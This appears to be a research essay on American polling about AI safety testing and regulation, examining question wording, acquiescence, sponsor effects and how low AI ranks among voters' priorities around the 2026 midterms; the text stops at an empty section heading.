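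Voters consistently ranked standards above a ban and a ban above no regulation across the three pairings. An earlier poll by the institute, in January 2025, found the same order with stricter standards. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports that 73% chose standards that included approval by a government board before release, while 7% chose no regulation. The 2026 version left out the board and drew 78%, so requiring a government permit may reduce support by only a few points. The preference for a ban over no regulation was weaker in 2025, at 48% to 18%, and was almost equally common among Democrats and Republicans. Most of the growth since then has come from Democrats.

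Opinion on data centers showed a similar shift. When voters chose between banning new data centers in their community and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was data centers whose AI systems had to follow safety rules, 38% chose the ban and 47% chose the regulated centers. Democrats split evenly on that question, at 44% each. The 47% is a plurality, although AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* describes it as majority support. Regulated centers won 73% only when the other choice was unregulated ones, with no option to reject data centers altogether.

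That question combined the safety rules with job protections such as retraining for workers, so some voters may have stopped supporting the ban because of the retraining. The experiment shows that opposition to data centers depends partly on what alternatives are offered, but it can't show how much of the change was due to AI safety.

### Agreeing with the pollster, and having no way to say "not sure"

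Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out, which researchers call acquiescence. It is strongest when the statement sounds reasonable and no one has offered a different view. The institute's highest figures come from questions of this kind. In these, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it.

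*AI Principles* (2026), a February 2026 poll of 1,004 likely voters, gives a rough idea of how much a counterargument reduces support, because the same people answered questions with and without one. When voters rated a statement that operators must be able to shut down powerful AI promptly, 83% agreed and 3% disagreed. They also chose between a statement favoring human control with a dependable off switch and one favoring more independent AI on the grounds that strict controls slow progress. On that question, 77% chose human control and 11% chose more independent AI. The two questions don't describe exactly the same idea, but hearing the counterargument seems to lower support by about 6 points.

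Researchers can also limit acquiescence by asking for agreement with opposite statements. Respondents in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) rated, from 1 to 7, their agreement with a statement in favor of government rules that slow AI down, and then with a statement against such rules. The researchers reversed the second score, so that a 7 became a 1, and averaged the two with a third item in favor of public campaigns to slow AI down. Someone who strongly agreed with all three statements would score 7, 1 and 7, for an average of 5. That is still above the neutral 4, because two of the three items favor slowing AI down, but well below the 7 they would average without the reversal.

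Leaving out "not sure" can have a larger effect. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) did not offer that option in its question about independent review, and 89% were in favor. When the AI Policy Institute asked about a bill requiring safety tests, 71% supported it and 16% were not sure. Opposition was nearly the same in the two polls, at 12% and 13%. If the institute's unsure voters had split like the rest, support would have been 71 / (71 + 13), or about 85%. On that assumption, the missing option accounts for about 14 points of the 18-point gap between the polls.

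Other differences between the polls could explain the rest, and some of those 14 points too. The institute told voters that opponents thought the bill would slow innovation and give the government too much control, whereas Verasight gave no arguments. The institute also surveyed likely voters about tests run by the companies, while Verasight surveyed adults in general about review by outsiders.

The result is much closer when a poll asks about regulation in general and lets people say they are unsure. According to Stanford HAI, 41% of Americans said federal AI regulation would not go far enough and 27% said it would go too far, a ratio of about three to two, while about a third were unsure. It is easier to agree that a dangerous product should have a safety test than to judge a whole body of rules.

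### Who writes the questions

Advocacy groups pay for much of the polling on AI safety. A sponsor can influence the results without dishonesty by choosing which policies to ask about, how to describe them and which figures to publicize. The AI Policy Institute presents its polls as independent research, but it also has a stated mission to "pressure lawmakers to take action". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which paid for the May poll of Republican voters, also campaigns for AI rules.

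Sponsors of polls on state AI laws have each asked the question that suited their case. In November 2025 TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, published a survey of 1,978 registered voters in which 75% wanted a single national AI policy. Many technology companies want to stop states from making their own AI laws, but only 16% of the AI Policy Institute's voters would do so, while 50% would let states regulate AI until Congress acts and 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely. The two results are compatible, because many people could want one national policy eventually and state laws in the meantime.

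The clearest example of sponsor effects is a poll on California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers of large AI models to adopt safety protocols and undergo audits. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) found in August that 28% of likely voters favored the bill and 46% opposed it. The question described a new state agency, fines of tens of millions of dollars for "small startup companies" and "orders from state bureaucrats". It did not mention safety or give any argument for the bill. Just before it, voters had read that AI could bring up to 11 million new jobs to California in five years. The polling memo names no sponsor, but *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post giving the supporters' account, attributes the poll to the bill's opponents.

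Economic Security Project Action, a co-sponsor of SB 1047, commissioned a national YouGov poll on the bill. *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reports that 80% of registered voters wanted the governor to sign it.

To settle the argument over wording, the AI Policy Institute's director, Daniel Colson, wrote new questions with Dean Ball, a researcher who was skeptical of regulating AI. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62% of 1,018 likely California voters were in favor and 25% were against, almost the same as the 65% to 25% that the institute had found with its own wording. The institute's sympathies seem to have made little difference in this case, while the hostile question lowered support by about 34 points.

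The joint poll also gives some indication of how a real political fight might affect support. When Colson and Ball set out the arguments at greater length and asked whose side voters agreed with, supporters of the bill led by 54% to 28%. When they named politicians, newspapers and experts on each side, the lead shrank to 48% against 33%. The lead therefore fell from 37 points to 15 within a single questionnaire, though the comparison is inexact because agreeing with a side is slightly different from supporting a bill.

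### Do people have an opinion about this at all?

Many people may have no opinion about AI testing until a pollster asks for one. The political scientist Philip Converse made the classic case for this doubt in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). He studied Americans who had answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On one question, about leaving electric power and housing to private business, the changes in their answers fitted a small group with stable opinions and a large group who answered as if at random.

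Researchers at the University of Cincinnati asked people whether Congress should repeal the "Public Affairs Act of 1975", a law that did not exist. About a third gave an opinion, according to the university's *Vanity Fair* (2019). That share fell to at most 10% when the interviewer offered "no opinion" as an answer, according to the psychology text *Other problems with polls*. After further experiments with three invented issues, Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986) concluded in *Opinions on Fictitious Issues* that people make up opinions largely because they are pressured to answer by the wording of the question and the way the interviewer handles "don't know".

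The same thing can happen with real laws that few people know well. In *Measuring Opinions vs. Non-Opinions*, Best and McDermott ran experiments on the USA Patriot Act, a counterterrorism law, and found that simple changes in wording and answer options moved opinion a great deal, which they attributed to the public's lack of knowledge. The polls on SB 1047 fit that explanation, since most respondents probably knew little more about the bill than the pollster had just told them.

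In June 2026, Verasight's poll asked people whether they trusted the US government or Anthropic more to decide if an Anthropic model was safe. Most (56%) said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) explains that the question was about a public dispute between the two that month. People can miss that story and still have a view about testing, so the 56% isn't the share with no opinion on testing. But it suggests that most people who supported a testing law were not following the biggest argument about model safety then in the news.

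If opinions are loosely held, mentioning a politician should also shift them easily. Verasight asked half of its respondents about a proposal to make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a public fund, and told the other half that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed it. Support was 69% without his name and 64% with it. Among Republicans, the figures were 59% and 48%. The 69% support for such a large transfer also casts doubt on the 89% support for testing. Neither question had a "not sure" option, and this format probably counts some general annoyance with AI companies as support for a policy.

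Still, invented opinions can't account for most of the support for testing. People who choose at random should land on each side about equally often. Jones's *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?* reports that when YouGov asked Britons about the fictitious act, 9% favored repeal and 9% opposed it. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 13% opposed the testing bill. If all of them had answered at random, about another 13% would have supported it at random, and at least 58% of the sample would have had some reason for saying yes. Some of them may just have liked the word "safety". But a belief that dangerous products need safety tests is a real opinion, even if the person has never applied it to AI before.

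Support does not seem to come mainly from ignorance. In the institute's poll, 80% of college graduates backed the testing bill, compared with 66% of other voters, and fewer graduates were unsure. Lundgren and Tallberg likewise found that, across their seven countries, people who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulating it. However, the most privileged respondents, those with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs, gave less priority to safety over innovation than other people did.

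Polls by organizations with no evident stake in AI rules, such as Quinnipiac, have also found support for testing. In the University of Maryland (2025) survey, large majorities still wanted testing after reading a balanced briefing, even though many of them found its arguments about the dangers of overregulation persuasive. These results make it hard to dismiss the majority as a product of one slanted question. They are weaker evidence that support would hold up through a long campaign against a particular bill, because most voters would hear far more from opponents than they would in a balanced briefing.

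### When safety has a price

Critics of AI rules say the rules will slow useful inventions and let China overtake the United States. Several pollsters have included these objections in their questions, and most people still choose the rules. In March 2025, Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* found that 62% of voters wanted strict rules to make AI safe and fair even if that slowed innovation, while 20% wanted fewer rules even if that increased the risks. A year later, the company asked about China directly. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in this April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters, a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead, and more Republicans favored the rules than opposed them.

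These voters do care about America's lead in AI. Most of those in Change Research's 2025 survey wanted to keep it and to slow China's progress. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that Americans also rate US leadership in AI as important to the national interest, and that older people rate it higher. Older people are also the strongest supporters of testing. They may see less conflict between testing and keeping the lead than policymakers in Washington do, since a test can also show whether a model would help an enemy build a weapon. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose a goal for AI policy, 71% picked keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies and preserving the country's advantage, while 17% picked giving developers the freedom to innovate.

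Fear of China weakens support somewhat. An older survey by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, found that 66% of Americans preferred policies that limit rapid AI development, but that the prospect of China becoming the world leader could weaken that support. Jones (2026) reports in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* that a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations that wants limits on AI, found guardrails more popular than the belief that America must lead China in technology.

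The largest measured drop in support came when a proposal involved giving up national control. Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, surveyed 2,036 people in early 2026, asking them to rate broad principles and then reconsider them with explicit trade-offs. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reports that support for international cooperation on AI fell from 47% to 34% once it meant that the United States would cede control. The AI Policy Institute also found weaker support, with 55% in favor and 26% against, when it asked about safety standards shared with other countries and included the argument that China would carry on without restrictions. A testing law that applied only in the United States would not require ceding control, so it might avoid this loss of support.

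Most of these questions name a drawback without saying how large it would be. "Even if it slows innovation" could mean a chatbot that arrives a month late or a cancer drug that arrives five years late, and respondents can imagine whichever delay they find easier to accept. Fathom did test principles against higher costs for taxpayers and legal risks for companies, and its researchers concluded that child safety, corporate accountability and verifiable standards remained priorities. But respondents don't have to give anything up when they accept a drawback in a survey. A voter who would accept slower progress in return for safer AI may be much less willing to give up a candidate who promises lower prices.

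## How low AI ranks among voters' priorities, and how the question changes the answer

When pollsters ask Americans for their single most important issue, between 1% and 3% name AI, technology or AI data centers. Yet in exit polls at the November 2026 midterms, more than half of voters called data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Both results can be accurate, because voters can call many issues important but must rank data centers above prices, corruption and a war to name them as their top issue. None of these polls measured how much voters care about testing AI before release, so they are only indirect evidence on that question.

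### Gallup's monthly question

Every month Gallup telephones a random sample of adults and asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?", without reading out a list of answers. Gallup then sorts the responses into categories such as "Immigration" or "Healthcare". AI has no category of its own. The nearest is "Advancement of computers/technology", and Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026) puts it below 0.5% in every month from January to July 2026 except April, when it reached 1%. It was also at 1% in December 2025 (Gallup, 2026) and in August and September 2026. In September, Gallup found 30% of adults naming the government or poor leadership, 10% immigration and 7% war in the Middle East. In July, 11% had named the high cost of living and 11% the economy in general.

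In a sample the size of July's (1,200 people), one or two respondents could account for August's increase. Two months in a row at 1% make a real rise a little more likely, but even that would only be from almost nobody to about one adult in a hundred.

The July percentages add up to 133% because Gallup counts every problem a person mentions. Someone who says "inflation, and the border" goes into two categories. Subtotals count each person once, so the separate economic answers added up to 31%, but only 28% of adults gave at least one. The 1% for technology is therefore the share who mentioned it at all, even after another problem.

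The category is both too wide and too narrow to measure concern about AI. It could include a parent worried about phones in schools. But somebody who says AI will take people's jobs might be counted under unemployment, and somebody angry that a data center has raised her electricity bill under the cost of living. The published tables don't show how often that happens.

A low score doesn't mean politicians can safely ignore an issue, either. In July 2026 gun control was also below 0.5%, abortion was at 1%, and nobody in Gallup's sample mentioned Social Security. Few members of Congress would conclude that they could cut Social Security without losing votes. People were telling Gallup what was bothering them that month, and Social Security benefits were being paid as usual.

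### Other questions that people answer in their own words

If people can give only one or two answers, an issue that many of them would rank third or fourth gets few mentions. The Associated Press and NORC avoid this by letting people list up to five. AP-NORC's *2026* (2025) asked 1,146 adults in December 2025 "which problems would you like the government to be working on" in the coming year. Immigration came first at 44%, followed by the economy in general at 22% and health care reform at 21%. Taxes came tenth at 13%. AI missed the top ten, so at most about 13% of people named it. The share was probably much lower, because the report discusses several topics that only 3% or 4% of people raised and never mentions AI.

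The same survey shows how much results can depend on how answers are sorted into categories, which was done first by software and then checked by a human coder. Between December 2024 and December 2025, mentions of inflation fell from 29% to 17%, while mentions of the cost of living or personal finances rose from 8% to 18%. People seem to have kept worrying about prices but used different words. Answers about AI could similarly be scattered among jobs, energy, children and national security.

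In July 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 2,779 registered voters to name the one issue they most wanted to hear their local candidates for Congress discuss. Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026) report the results in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*. Economic issues were named by 29% of voters, government ethics and reform by 9%, immigration by 7% and health care by 5%. AI was not among the answers listed, but the list included only those that reached 4%, so 3% of voters could have named it. The listed answers account for only 58% of voters, and the rest named a wide range of less common subjects or none.

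In February, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 2,000 registered voters to name, in a few words, "the most important political issue right now". The pollsters had no separate category for AI, so any answers about it must have been counted under "other", which got 6%, or under a broader heading. They did have a category for Jeffrey Epstein, the late sex offender whose case was back in the news, and it got 2%.

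Lack of publicity can't fully explain these low figures. In a June 2026 survey of 1,033 registered voters by the communications firm Narrative Strategies (2026), 48% had recently seen, read or heard a lot about AI, compared with 36% for health care costs and access. Yet the voters Pew surveyed were more likely to want candidates to talk about health care than about AI. Some researchers use news coverage as a proxy for an issue's salience, but this would greatly overestimate the salience of AI.

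Senior congressional staff have a similar impression of voters' priorities. For Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), they picked the three issues they expected to matter most to voters in the midterms. Inflation and the cost of living were picked by 93%, and the economy by 74%. Only 6% picked AI or data centers, with little difference between Democratic and Republican offices. These answers show what members of Congress were probably hearing from their own advisers that spring, but they aren't evidence of what voters think.

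AI is hard to find in the answers from other countries too. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) reports what people in 107 countries said when asked, between March and October 2025, to name their own country's biggest problem. Most answers fell into 12 categories, none of which was technology. In the median country, 23% named the economy, 10% work, 8% politics and 7% safety. In the United States and Canada, a median of 16% named something outside the 12 categories, and some of them may have named AI.

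That study also shows how one problem can crowd out others. In Ukraine, 83% named safety or security and fewer than 10% mentioned any other problem, though Ukrainians presumably still care about schools and hospitals. In 2026, a war in Iran and rising prices competed for Americans' attention in a similar but milder way. An issue's share can fall because another problem has become more pressing, even if people care about the issue as much as before.

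### The conflicting polls of autumn 2026

Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that only 3% of voters in an October NBC News poll said AI data centers were the most important issue facing the country. Just before election day, commentators on X began citing the poll against the idea of a "data center election". A week after the vote, Brent Buchanan, the founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI was "literally the bottom option", at 1%, for what drove people's votes, as quoted by Mills (2026) in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

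The exit polls seemed to contradict both. In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial factor in their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major one, 56% in total (Lundry, *Data Center Doldrums*, 2026). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise says they were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue. The two polls may not be independent evidence, since American networks have long pooled their exit polling and both found 76% opposed to a data center in their own community.

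The table sets out what each pollster had voters do. TrueDot.ai surveyed 1,952 registered voters in late October, and OpenAI paid for the work.

| Survey | What voters did | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cygnal, after the election (Mills) | Said what drove their vote | AI | 1% |
| NBC News, October (Reason) | Named the most important issue facing the country | AI data centers | 3% |
| TrueDot.ai, October (Lundry) | Named the most important issue in their vote | Data centers | 3%, 14th of 15 issues |
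| AP Voter Poll, election (Lundry) | Rated the issue's importance to their vote | AI data centers | About 25% "crucial" |
| NBC News exit poll (Lundry) | Rated the issue's importance to their vote | AI and data centers | 23% "crucial", 33% "major" |

In the top three rows, respondents could choose only one issue, while in the exit polls voters rated each issue separately. If every voter considered prices crucial and data centers a major factor, 100% would say in an exit poll that data centers mattered, but 0% would name them as their top issue.

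In NBC's exit poll, as Lundry reports, 90% of voters gave a high rating to government corruption, 89% to the cost of living, 74% to the war in Iran, 73% to immigration enforcement and 56% to AI and data centers. Every issue on this list had a majority, and AI and data centers had the smallest. The five figures add up to 382%, so the average voter gave a high rating to nearly four of the five issues.

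About one voter in four called AI data centers crucial in the Associated Press's election survey, close to the 23% in NBC's. The headlines differed because NBC's 56% also included people who chose "major". In the AP poll, roughly half of voters called the cost of living and corruption crucial, according to EconoTimes' *Four in 10 Voters Said Their Congressional Vote Was Meant to Oppose* (2026). About half as many voters called data centers crucial as said so of the leading issues, a respectable result for a subject that was barely in national politics two years earlier.

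The leading issues have a much bigger advantage when voters must pick one top concern than when they rate each issue separately. In a spring 2026 poll for CoinDesk, a cryptocurrency news site, 2% named AI as their top concern and 1% named cryptocurrency, which came last. But Guavy's *Crypto Lags Behind in Voter Priorities Ahead of Midterms* reports that in the same poll, 22% called cryptocurrency an important issue and 40% would vote for a candidate who shared their view of it.

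### An experiment on the wording

Lundry describes how TrueDot.ai tested one likely source of inflated ratings. The pollsters asked a random half of their sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". They first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if the voter said yes. Just 33% of this second half said the positions had influenced their vote.

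With about 976 people in each half, a gap of 24 points is far too large to be due to chance. The direct wording implies that data centers had some influence and leaves the voter to decide how much. Many people accept that implication, much as people in the previous section's experiments went along with whatever a pollster had just read out.

OpenAI builds data centers and would benefit if politicians thought voters didn't care about them. That is a reason for caution about which of TrueDot's results became public. It does little to weaken the experiment, because both halves came from the same sample and differed only in the question they were asked. The 3% who named data centers as their top issue also matches the figure from NBC's poll, which OpenAI had nothing to do with.

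NBC's 56% is close to TrueDot's 57%. If exit-poll voters had first had an easy chance to say that data centers made no difference, perhaps a third would still have said they made one. This is a guess, because the two pollsters used different answer scales and NBC interviewed people who had voted. But the evidence is consistent with data centers being decisive for very few people, quite important to about a quarter, and of some influence on perhaps a third.

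### What people meant by "AI data centers"

Reason argues that the 3% understates how much data centers mattered. Voters' main objection to data centers is that they could raise electricity prices, and a plurality in NBC's October poll named the cost of living as their top concern. Voters who are angry about their power bills and blame a nearby data center have to choose between naming data centers and naming the cost of living. Most would probably name the cost of living, because it also covers groceries and rent.

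Voters' worries about data centers don't show that they were thinking about AI safety. When TrueDot asked what worried people about data centers, 23% said higher electricity bills, 15% said strain on the power grid, and 15% said harms from AI. Even people who said "harms from AI" might have meant lost jobs or fake videos rather than the dangers that evaluators look for in a new model. Lundry, who tracked the local ballot measures on data centers, concludes that the election was about affordability and that data centers were the part of that issue voters could see. A testing law would not lower electricity bills, so politicians can't treat the 56% as a measure of demand for such a law.

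Asking about the government's agenda instead of the voter's own choice also raised the figure. In the TrueDot survey, 10% picked data centers as a priority for Washington in 2027, compared with the 3% who called them the top issue in their vote. The economy got 38% and grocery costs 27%. People can want Congress to deal with an issue that didn't affect their vote, and that may be closer to how supporters of AI testing feel.

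Buchanan found a similar split at Cygnal. Mills reports that people who had put AI last among the things that drove their vote were much more interested when the pollsters asked which industries Democrats should now crack down on, and placed AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Mills doesn't give the wording of either question, so the 1% suggests that AI ranked near the bottom but isn't reliable as an exact figure.

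A larger post-election survey, of 3,000 midterm voters by the progressive polling group Navigator Research, found the same combination. *The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026) reports that inflation and the cost of living motivated more of these voters than anything else, and that health care, corruption, immigration and the war with Iran were also motives. AI is not among the main motives it lists. Yet the same voters preferred the progressive position on AI policy to the conservative one by double digits, according to *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (Navigator Research, 2026). Navigator wrote both positions, so a conservative pollster might have found a smaller lead.

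### "Most important problem" mixes importance with trouble

Political scientists have been arguing about these measures since long before anyone polled on AI. Christopher Wlezien's *On the Salience of Political Issues* (2005) makes the best-known criticism of Gallup's question, which is that "most important problem" combines how important an issue is to people with how badly it is going at the moment. The economy matters to people in good years too, but fewer of them call it a problem then. Wlezien found that Americans' answers about the economy and foreign affairs moved largely with conditions.

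People can care about an issue without listing it as a priority, as the example of abortion suggests. In AP-NORC's surveys, 2% of Americans listed abortion or women's rights in 2020, before the Supreme Court's 2022 decision in *Dobbs* ended the constitutional right to abortion. The figure was 16% in December 2024 and 4% a year later. Most of the people who stopped listing it probably still cared about abortion but thought other issues needed the government's attention more urgently.

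Gallup suggests that politics, history and the media also shape which problems people name. In its 107-country study, 21% of people in the United Kingdom named immigration as the country's biggest problem. The shares in the United States, Sweden and Norway were much lower, although the foreign-born make up a similar part of the population in all four. AI could therefore rise in the rankings if politicians started fighting about it, even if what AI systems do stayed the same.

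Wlezien's criticism applies especially to testing AI before release, because supporters want testing to prevent harm. A voter might think it vital that companies check whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and still be right not to list AI-made biological weapons among the problems facing the country today. Hardly anyone would answer Gallup by naming a missing safety procedure. The 1% reflects how much trouble people think technology is causing now, and is a much weaker guide to how they would react if Congress blocked a testing law.

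This can explain only so much. Pew's question didn't use the word "problem", and respondents could have said they wanted candidates to talk about preventing a future disaster, but fewer than 4% named AI. In *Distinguishing Between Most Important Problems and Issues?* (2011), Will Jennings and Wlezien compared British answers about the most important "problem" and the most important "issue" and found them largely the same, so most people who hear "issue" seem to think of a problem.

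### Open questions, lists and the threat of nuclear war

Nuclear war, another technological danger, is probably the closest precedent for AI here. In *The Perceived Threat of Nuclear War, Salience, and Open Questions* (1986), Howard Schuman, Jacob Ludwig and Jon Krosnick examined why so few Americans named it as the most important problem when other polls had found widespread worry about it. More people chose nuclear war from a list than mentioned it in response to an open question. An open question is partly a memory test, and people answer with whatever comes to mind first.

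A list can also distort the results badly. For *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion* (1987), Schuman and Jacqueline Scott deliberately drew up a poor list of four problems that people rarely mention: the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalized abortion and pollution. About 2% of respondents named any of the four when asked an open question, but 60% chose one when given the list, even though the instructions allowed them to name a different problem. Respondents took the list as a guide to the sort of answer the researchers wanted.

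By this reasoning, putting AI on a list should raise its share, and leaving the economy off the list could probably raise it a great deal. But lists that included the usual rival issues raised it little. Data centers got 3% in TrueDot's survey, where voters chose among 15 issues, and Cygnal's 1% was also for a listed option. Those shares are at most a few points above the result from Gallup's open question, and the subjects differ. Forgetting about AI therefore seems to be a small part of why people don't name it.

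Rankings from lists deserve extra suspicion because they depend on how the pollster divides up the subjects. Splitting the cost of living into groceries, rent, gasoline and electricity would add three items that could push AI further down, even if no voter changed her mind. Merging AI with data centers, as NBC's exit pollsters did, probably raises the share of voters who choose it. A rank of "14th of 15" sounds worse than "3%" but adds little information.

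Asking for a second choice helps with a different weakness, which is that a single choice misses voters who rank AI just below another issue. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), voters pick the biggest issue facing the country from 16 options in random order, then the second biggest from the rest. The random order keeps any one issue from always benefiting from a place near the top. A voter who always puts prices first can still name AI second. The question still misses the woman from the first section who would rank AI fifth, though AP-NORC's five answers might include her concern.

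### Measuring importance through choices

In *A Choice-Based Measure of Issue Importance in the Electorate* (2020), Chris Hanretty, Benjamin Lauderdale and Nick Vivyan infer how much issues matter to people from what they are willing to give up, instead of asking them directly. They first asked people in the United Kingdom for their positions on 34 issues, then had them choose between sets of positions that differed from their own in various ways. If people regularly accept a departure from their position on one issue to avoid a departure on another, the second issue must matter more to them. A statistical model combines many of these choices into a weight for each issue.

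British voters attached considerable importance to the death penalty, even though the main parties were not debating it at the time. Hardly anyone would have named it as the country's most important problem. People can leave an issue out of their answers to an open question because it is absent from politics, yet it can still affect their choices when someone raises it.

A study of AI testing along these lines might ask supporters of testing to choose between two candidates, one who opposes testing but shares their view on taxes and one who supports testing but disagrees with them on taxes. If 45% chose the candidate who supports testing, testing would matter to them almost as much as taxes do. If only 10% did, it would matter far less. The experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg described earlier also had people choose between random pairs, but every pair was about AI rules, so it can't show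 how much voters would give up on other issues to get those rules.

Such a study would probably put testing higher than Gallup does, because everyone in the experiment would know where both candidates stood on it. In a real campaign few voters find out, and an issue they never hear about can't affect their vote. The method estimates how much testing could count if a candidate made it an issue, which would help a politician decide whether to do so. It is less useful for explaining an election like that of 2026, when few candidates made it one.

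### Does calling an issue important predict the vote?

All the exit-poll ratings assume that people know what influenced them. Thomas Leeper and Joshua Robison tested that assumption in *More Important, but for What Exactly?* (2020), using American election surveys and an experiment in which people chose between candidates. If the assumption holds, people who call an issue important should be more likely than others to vote for the candidate who agrees with them on it. But Leeper and Robison found that people's positions on an issue were about as closely related to their votes whether or not they called it important.

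One likely explanation is that voters judge importance after the fact. A Democrat who dislikes data centers but had many other reasons to vote against a Republican may sincerely tell an exit pollster that data centers were a major factor, even though she would have voted the same way if none had been built. NBC's 56% therefore doesn't show how many votes data centers changed.

The finding equally weakens the case for dismissing AI as an issue. If people who call an issue important hardly give it more weight than others do, people who leave AI off their lists might still give it some weight. Cygnal's 1% also comes from voters explaining their own behavior, so anyone who distrusts the 56% because voters are poor judges of their own motives should be nearly as careful with the 1%.

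Voters also need to see a difference between the candidates on an issue before it can affect their choice, however important they consider it. In the July survey by Daniller and colleagues, 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, while 22% agreed with the Democrats and 23% with the Republicans. That was the highest "neither" figure among the 12 subjects Pew asked about, well above the 33% for the budget deficit.

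## Why people who favour testing seldom make it a priority

Most people who want AI tested before release have more pressing worries, such as prices and the war in Iran. Those worries can't fully explain why they seldom make testing a priority, because AI also ranks low when people can name several problems or when a pollster compares dozens of issues. It probably also matters that few voters have experienced the kind of harm that testing would prevent, and that many don't see how their vote would affect it.

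### Competition from other problems

If people left AI off their lists only because they could name a limited number of issues, they would call it urgent when a pollster asked about it separately, and it would come just behind the leading issues in a long ranking.

Voters do call AI regulation urgent. Balara's *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) describes a Fox News poll from May in which 40% of registered voters said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% said it was very urgent. Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* describes a poll in which 81% of voters said it was essential or important for the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. As with the exit-poll ratings, voters could say the same about other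 issues.

Other problems were taking up a lot of voters' attention. Just before the midterms, the economy, health care and the Iran war led voters' priorities in Gallup's polling (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). An October AP-NORC survey found that about 8 in 10 registered voters wanted the next Congress to make lowering the cost of living one of its highest priorities, and about 7 in 10 wanted the same for ending the war (Sanders and Catalini, 2026, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*).

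AP-NORC's open-ended surveys show some issues crowding out others. The share of Americans who listed at least one problem with personal finances rose from 31% in December 2024 to 43% a year later, while focus on many other issues declined. But mentions of health care also rose, from 33% to 41%.

In January 2026, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in polling by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic firm (*AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, 2026). Even without the ten leading issues, it would have ranked only 19th. Yet AI had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue, although 61% of Americans said their lives had become less affordable during that time. Brad Carson, a campaigner for AI rules, told The Verge that pollsters had never seen an issue climb the rankings faster. Voters can therefore take more interest in AI while struggling with prices, and lower inflation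 alone would probably not make it a leading issue.

### Worries that go under another heading

Pollsters may count many worries about AI under jobs, prices or children's welfare. If so, AI matters to many more people than the rankings suggest.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* and concluded that the public sees AI as one of a set of changes that make life more pressured and less stable. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, had a similar impression. At the post-election event that Mills covered, he said voters "were mad that they felt like the world was spinning faster".

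Jobs offer the best test of whether voters express their fear of AI as concern about another issue, because pollsters have measured worry about AI and jobs directly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) found that in early 2026, 41% of employed Americans were somewhat or very worried that AI could cost them their job or some of their hours. Three in ten adults weren't working, so this comes to 29% of all adults, and only 10% were very worried. If these people were expressing their fear of AI as a fear of unemployment, many voters should name jobs as their top issue.

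Hardly any voters name jobs or children's welfare, two subjects that could include concerns about AI. In the July survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 29% of voters named an economic issue, including 15% who named the cost of living, 7% the general economy and 4% taxes. That leaves about 3% for jobs and every other economic subject combined. Even if all of those voters had AI in mind, counting them under AI would raise its share by only about 3 points. Children's welfare isn't among the subjects that reached 4% either.

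Some of the 15% who named the cost of living may also have been worried about AI. In the spring, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 38% of adults expected AI to have a bad effect on household utility costs. Some of the 7% who named the economy in general may have been thinking of AI's effect on jobs. But counting these answers as concern about AI would raise its rank without showing any more demand for testing, since testing would not lower anyone's bills.

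Worry about AI and jobs is also less personal than it first appears. In Blue Rose's March survey, 79% were concerned that young people would find fewer jobs because of AI, while 56% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI within a year. When the question left out AI and asked about losing a job for any reason, only 52% were concerned. That figure should be at least as high as the 56%, because it includes jobs lost to AI, so mentioning AI seems to make people report more worry.

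Kornbluh and Rodney note that unemployment was 4.3% in March 2026, about the same as before the pandemic. Most people worried about their jobs therefore still had work. People who fear for their jobs also don't necessarily look to politicians for help. In the focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, participants cared a great deal about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. This may explain AI's low ranking better than any mistake in sorting answers does.

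### What people see for themselves

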